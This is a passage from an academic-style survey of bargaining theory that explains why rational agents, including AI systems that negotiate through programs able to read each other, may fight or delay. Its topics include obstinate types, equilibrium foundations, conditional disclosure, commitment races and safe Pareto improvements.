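An obstinate player may be rational, in the sense of maximising expected utility, but have preferences that are unforgiving in Clifton's sense. Two such players behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to. Anna and Bruno may therefore lack common knowledge of each other's preferences even though the rationality of both is never in doubt.

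Abreu and Gul mention rules of thumb and bargaining conventions as other sources. In *Optimally Stubborn*, Sanktjohanser (2022) gives the example of a manager who sends an employee to state a demand but doesn't authorize him to change it. Bruno may not be able to tell such an employee from someone who can negotiate.

Another answer comes from evolution. In *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, Abreu and Sethi (2003) assume that rational players lose some payoff because their behaviour is more sophisticated. They show that, however small this loss is, a population can be evolutionarily stable only if it includes some obstinate players.

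To see why, suppose in the symmetric example that 60 is the only obstinate demand in the population, and that being rational lowers a player's payoff by 1 unit per negotiation. A rational player then expects 39 units instead of 40. An obstinate player avoids this loss but never concedes, so she gets nothing when she meets another obstinate player. If 8.5 per cent of the population is obstinate, her average payoff is also 39. Obstinate players would do better than rational ones and multiply if their share were below 8.5 per cent, and would do worse and decline if it were above. Even a loss of 0.04 units from being rational would keep 1 per cent of the population obstinate.

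Other obstinate demands could upset this balance, and Abreu and Sethi find that stability restricts which types can coexist and in what proportions. Even so, according to their 2001 working paper, stable populations range from those that agree immediately to those that waste the entire prize.

Selection can favour unusual preferences even when being rational takes no extra effort. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) found that dispositions other than maximising one's own payoff generally emerge, because they change how other people act. If people give way to someone who hates to compromise, that person can gain more from their concessions than they lose by refusing to compromise.

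### Does the choice of types decide the answer?

The result may depend on which irrational types the modeller chooses. Abreu and Gul's article includes an example, which they credit to a referee. Suppose the obstinate Anna asks for 60 but would take 48. Bruno can then offer 48, which Anna accepts if she is obstinate. If she is rational, she can refuse, which shows that she is rational, and still get about 50 in the ordinary bargaining that follows. Showing rationality no longer amounts to conceding, and the timing of offers can matter again. Abreu and Gul thought a sufficiently rich set of types might restore their result, but they didn't prove it.

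Sanktjohanser makes a more damaging change by letting stubborn players choose their opening demand, though they still can't concede. She proves that when stubborn players are rare, rational players can end up with any feasible payoff, and delays of any length can occur.

How much Anna gets depends on what Bruno infers from her demand. Suppose almost everyone asks for 60, and Bruno would take a request for 50 as a sign that Anna is rational. He would then wait for her to give in, and she would get 40, no more than she expects from asking for 60. Neither player can avoid the waste by asking for less. For the same reason, both players could keep demanding 90, which would leave each with about 10 units and waste 80. In Abreu and Gul's model, this can't happen if some obstinate players always ask for about 50, because a moderate demand might then come from one of them.

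Defenders of the approach can reply that one suitable type may be enough. In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) studied games that usually have many equilibria, as the game between the union and the firm does. If there is a small chance that a player is a type who insists on a particular share and carries out a particular threat until she gets it, a rational player can secure nearly that share by imitating that type. Both sides can do this, and their shares add up to almost everything there is to divide, which leaves little room for wasteful strikes.

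This reply has limits too. Abreu and Pearce assume that players can tell types apart from the start. *Indeterminacy of Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Wolitzky 2011) showed that a larger set of types, with the same small total probability, can support almost any efficient division that gives each side at least what it could secure alone. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning 2016) found that when players face an uncertain deadline, the limiting division depends on whether obstinate types make fixed demands or follow more complex strategies.

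Sanktjohanser thinks that which stubborn types a model should use depends on the dispute. Abreu and Gul's types fit the employee with fixed instructions, who had no say in the demand. Sanktjohanser's fit a political leader who privately knows that backing down would ruin her at home and chooses her public demands with that in mind. Shinsuke Kambe's fit a manager who learns only after making a demand that her company won't let her lower it. Kambe's model leads to the same efficient division as Abreu and Gul's when the chance of being unable to lower a demand is small. The conclusion that small doubts cause little waste therefore seems more reliable for negotiations between firms than for crises between governments, whose leaders often know whether they could retreat from a public position when they choose it.

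## Does rationality imply equilibrium play?

In nearly every model so far, Anna and Bruno correctly expect each other's strategies and are uncertain only about each other's secrets. Equilibrium requires these correct expectations, but rationality doesn't, even when it is common knowledge. If Anna and Bruno are wrong about each other's strategies, they can fight without any stubborn types, shifts in power or secrets.

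### A game of two demands

Suppose that Anna and Bruno have no private information and that each must demand either 60 or 40 of the 100 units, without seeing the other's choice. If both demand 60, they fight, and each gets 30 on average. Otherwise each gets what they demanded, and if both demand 40, the remaining 20 units are wasted. Anna's payoff comes first.

| | Bruno demands 60 | Bruno demands 40 |
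|---|---|---|
| Anna demands 60 | 30, 30 | 60, 40 |
| Anna demands 40 | 40, 60 | 40, 40 |

Anna can get 40 for certain by asking for 40. If she asks for 60 and Bruno yields with probability q, she expects 60q + 30 × (1 − q) = 30 + 30q. This is more than 40 when q is above one third, so asking for 60 can be better for her even if she thinks Bruno probably won't yield. The same is true of Bruno, so if each thinks the other will yield with probability above one third, both ask for 60 and they fight.

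Thinking harder about each other doesn't necessarily correct Anna and Bruno's expectations. As in the earlier game where they could name any amount, both demands are rationalizable. Anna can expect Bruno to yield because she thinks he expects her to ask for 60, and so on through every layer of belief. Bruno can reason the same way about her. A fight can therefore be certain even when their rationality is common knowledge.

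The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player demands 60, the other demands 40, and they never fight. In the third, each player demands 60 with probability two thirds and 40 otherwise. Each then has a one in three chance of facing a demand of 40, which makes the two demands equally good. They fight four times in nine and get 40 each on average, which is 20 units less in total than in the other two equilibria.

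Rulers need not pick their demands at random under a reading of such equilibria that Harsanyi offered in 1973 and Myerson recommends. On this reading, players usually have some minor private reason to prefer one choice, which a simple model leaves out. Suppose a fight is worth anything from 29 to 31 to each player, with every value equally likely, and only that player knows the exact figure. In equilibrium, each demands 60 if a fight is worth more than about 29.7 to them, which happens 66 per cent of the time. Each player's demand depends on their own value for a fight, but the other player is as uncertain about it as if it had been picked at random.

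### If their beliefs come from a common prior

A common prior that covers the players' strategies reduces the danger of a fight. Suppose a dealer gives Anna and Bruno a card each, marked "high" or "low". Each sees only their own card and demands 60 if it is high and 40 if it is low. If their priors can differ, each may be sure, when holding a high card, that the other's is low. They then fight whenever both cards are high, and nothing limits how often that happens.

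With a common prior, Anna and Bruno agree on how often the dealer gives out each pair of cards. Anna is willing to demand 60 with a high card only if Bruno has a low card in at least a third of those deals. Two high cards can therefore be at most twice as common as a high card for her and a low one for him. The same condition for Bruno means that two high cards can be at most twice as common as a low card for her and a high one for him. So both cards are high in at most half of all deals, and they fight at most half the time.

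This limit holds even without a dealer. As Dekel and Gul explain, Aumann proved in 1987 that players who share a prior and are certain to be rational must behave as if they were following such a dealer, an arrangement known as a correlated equilibrium. Adam Brandenburger and Dekel showed the same year that without a common prior, the possible results are exactly those that rationalizability allows.

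Dekel and Gul doubt that this kind of common prior makes sense, because it has to describe a stage at which Anna doesn't yet know her own strategy, or perhaps even whether she is rational. They find it very questionable that real decision makers ever go through such a stage.

### What players must know to be in equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players would need to know for equilibrium to follow. They start by observing that if each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then everyone is making a best reply, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium.

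Players seldom know each other's choices, so the main results concern their conjectures, meaning the probabilities that each gives to the others' actions. For two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know three things: the payoffs, that both are rational, and what each other's conjectures are. The proof is short:

1. Suppose Anna thinks Bruno might make a certain demand.
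2. She knows that he is rational, so she knows that this demand must be a best reply to what he expects from her.
3. She also knows his payoffs and what he expects from her. So every demand she thinks possible really is a best reply to his conjecture.
4. The same holds for Bruno's conjecture about her. Each conjecture therefore contains only best replies to the other, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

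Anna and Bruno can both demand 60, each sure that the other will ask for 40, even when the payoffs and their rationality are common knowledge. But they cannot know each other's conjectures. If Anna knew that Bruno expected her to ask for 40, she would know that he would ask for 60, and she would no longer expect him to ask for 40.

Even players who meet all the theorem's conditions can fight, because the theorem concerns their expectations rather than their actions. Suppose each player thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other will demand 60, and both know this. These expectations form an equilibrium. Each player then does equally well with either demand, so both may demand 60 and fight. They could rule this out only if they knew each other's actual choices.

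The theorem for two players doesn't require common knowledge of anything. This surprised Aumann and Brandenburger, who concluded that nothing about the real world has to be common knowledge. Aumann had written in 1987 that "the common knowledge assumption underlies all of game theory". Their result doesn't affect Myerson's argument that intelligent players have common knowledge of the model, but equilibrium requires less of that knowledge than his definition implies. Equilibrium also requires players to know what each other expects, which his definition leaves out, because an analyst can know the whole game without knowing what Anna expects Bruno to do.

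The conditions are stricter with three or more players, who must also have a common prior and whose conjectures must be common knowledge. One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples shows why. Suppose Anna and Bruno each take the north or south road. She wants to meet him, and he wants to avoid her. A third person, Carla, can take 2 units for certain or make a bet that pays 3 if Anna and Bruno meet and nothing otherwise.

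Anna and Bruno each think the other is equally likely to take either road. Carla also thinks this about each of them, but she believes they will choose the same road with probability 3/4. The bet is then worth 2.25 to her, so she takes it. All three are rational, and their beliefs can be common knowledge. But in a Nash equilibrium people choose independently, so Anna and Bruno would choose the same road only half the time and the bet would be worth 1.5. A common prior rules out Carla's belief. Anna thinks Bruno is equally likely to take either road whichever one she takes herself, so anyone who shared her prior would have to treat their choices as independent.

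### Can players know what others expect?

Aumann and Brandenburger suggest how a player might know someone else's conjecture. A woman buying a car knows that the salesman has statistics about how customers bargain, and she has seen them herself, so she knows what he expects from her, though he may not know that she knows. They add that they don't want to make too much of this story. The story would fit a union and a firm in an industry with many published settlements better than two rulers in an unprecedented crisis.

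Dekel and Gul point out that the condition is stronger than it looks. People can be certain of something false, but if Anna and Bruno are both certain of the same pair of conjectures, they must be right, because each knows their own. Dekel and Gul doubt that it is safe to rely on Nash equilibrium without some other foundation, especially when there are more than two players.

Players can't solve the problem just by assuming that everyone will predict correctly. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, argues that players sometimes can't all know both that everyone is rational and that everyone's predictions will be correct. In the demand game, if Anna knows that Bruno will predict her demand and respond sensibly, she asks for 60 and counts on him to yield. Bruno reasons the same way about her, and they can't both be right. But Dekel and Gul's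 objection to cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma seems to apply to this argument too. Anna assumes that Bruno's prediction will be correct whichever demand she considers, but her choice can't change a prediction he has already made.

### Learning

If Anna and Bruno have many disputes, they may learn what to expect. Suppose they play the demand game repeatedly, with a new 100 units each time. Each assumes that the other yields with some fixed probability and estimates it from past behaviour. Each starts as if the other had already yielded in two of three earlier disputes, and asks for 40 whenever the two demands look equally good.

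They fight in the first three disputes, after which each puts the other's chance of yielding at one third. Both therefore ask for 40 in the fourth. This raises their estimates to three in seven, so they fight twice more and then both ask for 40 again. This cycle of two fights followed by one dispute in which both ask for 40 repeats forever. Their estimates settle near one third, which is how often each yields and also the probability of yielding in the equilibrium where they randomise. But they fight two times in three, rather than the four times in nine expected in that equilibrium, because they always change their demands together. Each averages about 33 units per dispute and could have had 40 by always asking for 40.

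A small difference between them can break the pattern. If Bruno starts as if he had seen Anna yield only once in two disputes, they fight once. His estimate of the chance that she yields then falls to one third and he asks for 40, while her estimate for him is still one half and she asks for 60. From then on, each sees the other do what they expected, so they never fight again.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players can learn to play an equilibrium. Their players repeat a game forever, maximise expected utility given their beliefs about each other's strategies, and update those beliefs correctly. If no player gives probability zero to any course of events that has a real chance of happening, the players eventually predict each other almost perfectly. Their behaviour then comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, which can still be wasteful, as the union's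 strikes were.

In the first example, Anna and Bruno don't meet the condition. Someone who yields with a fixed probability has no chance of following one exact pattern forever, so both have ruled out what is really happening. They could avoid this by considering more patterns, but that tends to make them harder for each other to predict. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are broad enough to let them learn a varied set of strategies, their best replies to those beliefs fall outside the set.

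Learning also takes repetition. Firms and unions may negotiate every few years, but a ruler who guesses wrong in her first major war may not get another chance.

### Focal points and conventions

Culture can also help people coordinate by making one equilibrium stand out as what Schelling called a focal point. Myerson's example involves two suspects whom the police regularly arrest together and accuse of crimes that carry up to six days in jail. A suspect who confesses takes one day off his own expected sentence and adds five to the other's. Because the suspects face this choice repeatedly, the game has many equilibria, and Myerson expects the outcome to depend on whether they see themselves as comrades or rivals. In one equilibrium, they stay silent when innocent and confess when guilty, and he suggests that much of people's faith in the legal system rests on the idea that suspects should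 play it.

A convention can give players knowledge of each other's conjectures, which rationality alone does not provide. If everyone in Anna and Bruno's country knows that the elder claimant asks for 60 and the younger for 40, each knows what to do and what the other expects. Neither gains by departing from the custom. If Bruno is the younger, he may resent it, but he prefers 40 units to a fight.

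Conventions can also cause a clash. Suppose Anna comes from a place where the larger share goes to the elder claimant, and Bruno from one where it goes to whoever already occupies the land. If Anna is older and Bruno occupies the land, both ask for 60 with full confidence, because each is following a rule that has always worked.

### Bargaining without equilibrium

Some theorists study bargaining without assuming equilibrium, for example by asking what a player can be sure of getting. In the demand game, Anna can secure 40 by asking for 40, whatever Bruno does. If both played this safely, they would never fight, but they would leave 20 units unclaimed. *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality* applies this approach to players who might be committed to the demands they announce. In that model, a player knows that her opponent is rational and that he thinks there is at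 least a small chance she is committed. She can guarantee herself more by announcing a demand that changes over time, whereas Abreu and Gul's obstinate types always ask for the same share.

Another approach keeps expected-utility maximisation but lets players be wrong about what would happen after an unexpected move. Dekel and Gul discuss how such moves can undermine backward reasoning. In the three-round version of Rubinstein's game, Anna offers Bruno 9 units, and he should accept anything above that. Suppose she offers 10 and he refuses. If she decides that he must be irrational, she may no longer trust him to accept a tiny share in the last round. She might then settle for less than 90 in the second round, in which case refusing benefited him. Aumann derived the usual result from common knowledge of rationality in 1995, but Dekel and Gul note that his players treat a surprising move as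 a slip and infer nothing from it about the future.

In *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty*, Friedenberg (2019) lets players learn from surprises. They keep believing that the other side is rational as long as its behaviour has some rational explanation. Bruno, for example, could rationally have refused 10 if he hoped that Anna would accept less than 90 in the next round. The players also correctly predict what will happen and are uncertain only about what would follow a surprise. Friedenberg proves that they can still take a long time to agree, even though they know each other's payoffs.

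The cause is what Friedenberg calls second-order optimism. Suppose there are many rounds, a unit received one round later is worth 0.9 units now, and both players expect Bruno to propose an even split in the next round. Waiting for that split is worth 45 to each of them, so both would prefer an even split today. But Anna fears that a generous offer today would make Bruno think he could get 70 in the next round. That would be worth 63 to him now, so he would refuse anything less, and she could keep at most 37. This is less than the 45 she expects from waiting, so she makes an offer she knows he will refuse.

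Bruno might have accepted 46 today. Anna thinks an offer of 46 would make him too optimistic, though she isn't too optimistic herself and doesn't think he is yet. In the model of the union and the firm, both sides were also afraid to suggest an early settlement, but each was right about how the other would react. Anna can be wrong about Bruno's reaction and never find out, because she never makes the offer.

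The optimists in Yildiz's model could still agree at once, but they were in equilibrium, so Anna knew exactly which offers Bruno would accept.

In the *Supplement to "Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty"* (2019), Friedenberg argues that private information explains delay poorly when the parties have known each other for years. A firm that has seen a union back down knows that the union was able to do so at the time. It can suspect the union of being obstinate now only if it thinks the union has since lost that ability. That may happen when a union gives a new leader different incentives, but the firm has strong reason to find out about them.

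The supplement also shows a limit to the explanation. With only three rounds, if the model includes every belief the players might hold, they agree at once, with 91 for Anna and 9 for Bruno. Delay in such a short negotiation therefore requires the players to take for granted that the other doesn't hold certain beliefs. Friedenberg adds that it isn't known whether a model with all the required beliefs exists.

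### A list of causes

In the essay about advanced AI, Clifton tried to list every way rational agents can reach an inefficient outcome. The reasoning also applies to any other agents who maximise expected utility. The list separates causes that can operate when the agents are in equilibrium from those that depend on mistaken expectations.

| Cause | Can it operate in equilibrium? | Example |
|---|---|---|
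| Private information that the agents can't or won't disclose | Yes | Anna makes a risky demand without knowing how tough Bruno is |
| Inability to commit to a better outcome | Yes | Anna attacks before Bruno grows stronger |
| An indivisible prize and no way to randomise | Yes | Anna and Bruno fight over a crown and can't draw lots |
| An inefficient equilibrium when a better one exists | Yes | The union strikes for two periods before signing |
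| Miscoordination | No | Both demand 60, each expecting the other to yield |
| Fear that the other side punishes cooperation | No | Anna refuses to cooperate because she thinks Bruno will punish her if she does |

Clifton considers the fourth cause unlikely and the last one, which matters mainly for agents that can read each other's plans before acting, implausible. Suppose Anna and Bruno send computer programs to negotiate, and each program can inspect the other. Anna could send one that cooperates with any program that will cooperate in return. But if she thinks Bruno's program might punish a program like that and only refuse to cooperate with a hostile one, she may prefer to send a hostile one.

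Clifton argues informally that the list is complete, apart from a few implausible cases:

1. Either the agents are in equilibrium or they aren't. If they are, either an efficient equilibrium was available, which is the fourth cause, or every equilibrium was inefficient.
2. Suppose every equilibrium was inefficient and the agents had complete information. A 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues says that agents who can make commitments conditional on each other's, and can randomise together, have an equilibrium for every efficient outcome that gives each more than they could secure alone. So these agents must have been unable to commit or unable to randomise.
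3. If they didn't have complete information, their private information could be the cause, provided that they couldn't or wouldn't disclose it.
4. If the agents weren't in equilibrium, either they were trying to reach an efficient equilibrium and failed to coordinate, or at least one of them chose a strategy that belongs to no efficient equilibrium.

### Does the list leave anything out?

Much of the argument holds because it divides cases by whether they meet a condition, but its descriptions of the causes are less reliable. Suppose Anna and Bruno can make any demand, and Anna asks for 80 because she thinks Bruno will panic and ask for 20. No equilibrium gives her 80, because Bruno would rather fight for an expected 30 than take 20. Her strategy therefore belongs to no efficient equilibrium, which should put her in the last row of the table. But she is hoping for an 80–20 division, which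 wastes nothing, and doesn't fear punishment, so she also fits Clifton's description of miscoordination. Clifton's claim that fear of punishment is the only reason for such a strategy applies to agents who can make conditional commitments, and Anna can't. For agents like her, miscoordination has to include overconfidence about the other side's willingness to yield.

Different priors are harder to fit into Clifton's list of six causes. When Anna and Bruno are each 75 per cent sure of winning and both know it, they have nothing to disclose, and they can fight in equilibrium. Clifton might put this case under inability to randomise, since both would still prefer a less destructive test of strength to a war. But if no such test exists, none of the six causes covers their disagreement about the odds. The theorem in step 2 doesn't help, because it applies to players who agree on what each outcome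 is worth. To make the list complete, Clifton would need to either assume a common prior or add a seventh cause.

Clifton's treatment of indivisible prizes is also inconsistent. The appendix lists them as a cause of inefficient conflict, but a footnote says that fighting over one is not inefficient for the agents. Each statement can be true by a different standard. Before Anna and Bruno fight over the crown, neither wants to give it up, so if they can't randomise, no alternative is better for both. After Anna has won, both would have been better off if she had received the crown without a fight. Clifton defines inefficiency by the second standard, so the appendix seems to be right.

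The delay between Friedenberg's bargainers can fit the fourth row of Clifton's list, which Clifton thought unlikely enough to leave out of the main text. It looks like miscoordination, because the bargainers may be wrong about how the other would respond to an early offer. But the list uses plain Nash equilibrium, which doesn't require sensible behaviour after moves that nobody makes. An observer who saw only the delay could therefore explain it by a Nash equilibrium in which Bruno really would have held out for 63.

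The main addition to Fearon's list is miscoordination. Fearon assumes that governments that can talk to each other will find an efficient equilibrium, which is persuasive when both sides want the same one. In the demand game, however, Anna wants the equilibrium in which she gets 60, and Bruno wants the other. Each can announce that they will ask for 60, but each would say so even if they planned to yield, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

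They could agree to toss a coin for the larger share. This would work better than tossing a coin for the crown, because the loser gets 40 units and has no reason to fight for an expected 30. Each would expect 50 from the toss. But if Anna thinks that Bruno is more than two thirds likely to yield, she expects more than 50 from refusing the toss and demanding 60, and Bruno may think the same about her.

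## Would the power to commit and to prove facts end conflict?

Many of the fights between Anna and Bruno happened because Bruno couldn't bind himself to a promise or prove how tough he was. Suppose both can now do these things perfectly.

Much of the research on this question is about computer programs, because one program can in principle read another's code and work out what it will do. AI researchers are interested because AI systems may negotiate on behalf of people, and may be able to let others inspect them in ways that people can't.

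### Programs that read each other

In the surprise-attack game, Anna and Bruno get 50 each if both keep the peace and 30 each if both attack, but one who attacks a peaceful opponent gets 60. To secure peace, Anna has to make her commitment depend on Bruno's, because if she binds herself to keep the peace whatever he does, he will attack to get 60 instead of 50.

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this could work. Each player hands over a program that reads the other player's program and then acts. Suppose Anna's program keeps the peace if Bruno's is an exact copy of it, and attacks otherwise. If Bruno hands over the same program, they get 50 each. If he hands over a different one, hers attacks and he gets at most 30. Neither gains by switching, so the two programs form a Nash equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games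 with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe it as an extreme example of what transparency and commitment can achieve.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that this arrangement is fragile, because the two programs attack each other if Bruno's programmer writes the same rule in slightly different code. Researchers have tried two solutions. One is a program that searches for a proof that the other program will keep the peace with it, and keeps the peace if it finds one. Two such programs keep the peace with each other.

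The other is a program that simulates its opponent. One time in a hundred, it keeps the peace without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates what its opponent would do against it and copies that action. When two such programs meet, each simulation contains another, but after about a hundred layers on average, one of them keeps the peace without simulating further. Each layer above then copies that choice, so both programs keep the peace. A program that always attacks gets only 0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 30 = 30.3 against this one, so Bruno has no reason to use it. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and the process may never end. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having all the programs read the same random numbers, so that they all stop simulating together.

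The power to commit and to prove facts does not make peace certain. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that the equilibria of the original game remain equilibria when players use programs. If Bruno's program attacks no matter what it reads, Anna can do no better than attack too.

### A theorem about conditional commitments

Clifton's list of causes relied on a 2010 theorem by Adam Kalai and colleagues. The theorem extends the idea to conditional commitments of any kind between players who can also randomise together. These players can reach inefficient outcomes in equilibrium, as long as each gets at least what they could secure alone. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that the players may also decline to commit.

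Anna's commitment can depend on Bruno's, and his on hers, without circularity because the theorem treats each commitment as an object with a name, and each person only needs to check which one the other has chosen. For example, Anna might choose "Treaty A", which means that she accepts 55 units if Bruno has chosen "Treaty B" and otherwise fights. Treaty B means that he accepts 45 units if she has chosen Treaty A and otherwise fights.

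With these powers, Anna and Bruno could avoid the preventive war. Bruno could bind himself to leave Anna 60 of tomorrow's units if she binds herself not to attack today. They could also toss a coin for the crown and bind themselves to accept the result. Governments might be able to make similar conditional commitments. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, suggest that countries in climate talks could pass bills that bind them only if other countries' bills contain certain terms.

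But the theorem doesn't determine which bargain Anna and Bruno will choose. In their original dispute, each can secure 30 by fighting, so every division from 30–70 to 70–30 can be an equilibrium. An arrangement in which they get 35 each and throw away the rest can also be an equilibrium.

The theorem also requires complete information. In 2013, Françoise Forges extended it to players with secrets, but in her version they can't prove what they know, so they still need a reason to be honest. In the example with secret strengths, commitments alone wouldn't stop weak players from pretending to be strong.

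### When silence gives the secret away

If Bruno can prove how much he would lose in a fight, he may end up revealing it even when he would rather keep it secret. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

Suppose his loss is 5, 10, 15 or 20 units with equal probability, and proof costs nothing. He and Anna follow the custom of splitting evenly what they save by not fighting, using the loss she expects him to suffer:

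1. If he stayed silent whatever his loss, Anna would expect it to be 12.5 and he would get 53.75. But with a loss of 5 he can get 57.5 by proving it, so he does.
2. Silence now suggests an average loss of 15, which gives him 52.5. With a loss of 10 he can get 55, so he proves that too.
3. Silence now suggests 17.5, which gives him 51.25. With a loss of 15 he can get 52.5, so he again offers proof.
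4. Only a Bruno who would lose 20 has nothing to gain from proof, so Anna knows what his silence means.

Unravelling is less certain if Anna makes a final demand. Suppose again that Bruno is soft with probability 0.8 and otherwise tough. If he proves that he is tough, she demands 55 and leaves him 45, which is what he expects from a fight, so he may not offer the proof. If she could promise him one extra unit for the proof, he would provide it and they would never fight. She would average 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 54 = 66.8 units, compared with 62 from her risky demand. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies people who don't benefit from being fully known, and finds that in some equilibria, being able to prove things leaves them worse off than having no proof to offer.

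When strength is the secret, proof stops the weak from pretending to be strong, so Anna and Bruno can divide the prize according to the true odds. The strong then get 70 on average and the weak 30, which is more than either expects from a fight.

Unravelling can fail if Anna isn't sure that Bruno has proof. Say that half of the tough Brunos have no proof and the other half always show theirs. When Bruno is silent, Anna is 89 per cent sure that he is soft, so she demands 70. Overall, they fight one time in ten.

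It can also fail because the proof reveals too much. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt from Slantchev and Tarar, a country can prove its military strength only by admitting inspectors, who will also discover where its defences are weak. Suppose Bruno has an unguarded depot in one of two places. If Anna raids the right place, she gains 10 units and Bruno loses 15. If she raids the wrong one, she loses 20. She won't guess, but she will raid if the inspectors tell her where the depot is. A tough Bruno who admits them ends up with 45 − 15 = 30, so he keeps them out and fights for an expected 45. Even under the custom of splitting the savings, he could gain only 7.5 units from proving that he is tough, which is less than the 15 he would lose in the raid.

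If Bruno could prove his toughness without revealing the depot, the difficulty would disappear. But Clifton notes that it may be hard to limit what an inspection reveals.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Bruno commits to admit the inspectors only if Anna has committed not to raid the depot and to leave him 46 units if he turns out to be tough. Anna commits to these terms only if Bruno has committed to admit the inspectors. If either refuses, there is no inspection and Anna makes her usual demand of 70. Under the agreement, a tough Bruno gets 46 instead of 45, a soft one still gets 30, and Anna averages 66.8 instead of 62, so neither gains by refusing.

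DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that players who can commit and prove facts can reach in equilibrium any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives every type at least what it could secure if the others punished it. For instance, the buyer and seller in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem could reveal their valuations and trade whenever the buyer's was higher, without money from an outsider.

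Making disclosure conditional also protects the player who has to punish. Anna may need to keep Bruno uncertain about her strength or plans to punish him effectively. Earlier researchers studied commitments to reveal everything unconditionally, which support fewer outcomes because a player who has already revealed her secrets is easier to exploit.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that implements the idea. It usually discloses only if the other program will disclose and keep to the agreement, but it has a small chance of disclosing without checking, so that the two don't wait for each other forever. This makes it slightly exploitable. If the chance is 1 per cent and nobody can get more than 100 units, a cheat can gain at most about 2 units.

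Clifton concludes that agents who can commit and prove facts always have an efficient equilibrium available, so if they don't disclose conditionally, it must be because they can't. That doesn't seem to follow, because they may also fail to coordinate on the efficient equilibrium.

### Incompatible commitments

Suppose Anna and Bruno hand over programs to play the game in which each demands 60 or 40. Anna thinks Bruno's program probably demands 60 but switches to 40 if it reads that hers always demands 60. Her best choice is then a program that always demands 60. If Bruno thinks the same about her, he makes the same choice, and they fight. This happens even though each program can read the other perfectly, because Anna and Bruno have to choose their programs before seeing each other's. DiGiovanni and colleagues give a similar example about scheduling a meeting.

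Economists had studied this danger long before. Vincent Crawford argued in 1982 that bargainers may deadlock because both try to bind themselves to demands without knowing whether either attempt will hold. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen developed the argument in 2008. Suppose Anna and Bruno can each try to bind themselves to demanding 70 out of 100, and each attempt succeeds half the time. If only one succeeds, the other accepts 30. If neither succeeds, they split evenly, and if both succeed, they fight.

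- If Bruno doesn't try, Anna gets 50 by not trying and an average of 60 by trying.
- If Bruno does try, she averages 40 by not trying and 45 by trying.

Both therefore try, and they fight one time in four. They average 45 each, but would have got 50 each if neither had tried. If each attempt worked nine times in ten, trying would still be the better choice, but they would fight 81 per cent of the time and average about 34. If attempts always worked, Anna would get 30 against a committed Bruno whether or not she committed, so even a tiny cost would deter her from committing too. Making commitments more reliable can thus make fighting more common, until commitments work almost every time. Clifton similarly warns that modest improvements in the ability to commit could increase the losses from conflict.

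Anna would do best to commit first and let Bruno see that she has. But Bruno also wants to be first, so both have reason to commit early, before they have thought carefully or learnt much about each other. Writers on AI call this the commitment races problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If checking the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's.

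The agents could each promise to back down if they discover a clash. But the group points out that each might fear the other will see this promise and exploit it by demanding more.

*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that the advantage of moving first can vanish if the other player's view of the move is even slightly unreliable. If Bruno is sure that Anna will ask for 40, he will treat a report that she has committed to 60 as a mistake and still ask for 60 himself. Committing to 60 would then start a fight, so Anna asks for 40.

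### Making the clash harmless

If Anna and Bruno can't be sure of avoiding a clash, they can try to make it less destructive. They could agree that if both demand 60, they will hold a lottery with the same odds as the fight. Each would then get 50 on average instead of 30.

But the lottery changes what they demand. If Anna thinks Bruno will yield with probability q, asking for 60 is now worth 60q + 50 × (1 − q), which is always more than 40. Both therefore ask for 60 every time and get 50 on average. This wastes nothing, but if Anna was 90 per cent sure that Bruno would yield, she expected 57 under the old rules, so she would reject the lottery. If she started asking for 60 because she counted on a lottery, she could also end up in a real fight with someone who hadn't agreed to a lottery.

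Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for "safe Pareto improvements", agreements that leave everyone at least as well off as the original game would have, however it would have gone. In their example, two countries send commissions to decide whether to claim a desert, and the countries will go to war if both claim it. The countries instead tell their commissions to leave the army at home but to treat a clash of claims as if it were as bad as war.

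Anna and Bruno could likewise send negotiators and pay them according to the old rules:

| Demands (Anna, Bruno) | What the negotiators earn for | What Anna and Bruno get |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 60 | 30, 30 | 50, 50 |
| 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 40, 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| 40, 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |

The negotiators face the same choices and rewards as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will make the same demands. If the negotiators would have randomised as in the game's third equilibrium, Anna and Bruno now average about 49 each instead of 40. Anna also has less reason to refuse than when Bruno proposed tossing a coin for the larger share, because she still gets her 60 if she is right that he will yield.

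This requires negotiators who care only about their pay. If Anna and Bruno negotiate for themselves, they know that a clash is worth 50 and will demand more. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study ways to improve the real payoffs without changing anyone's incentives. In some games, raising all of a player's payoffs by the same proportion achieves this. That is impossible in the demand game, because the 60–40 divisions already use up all 100 units.

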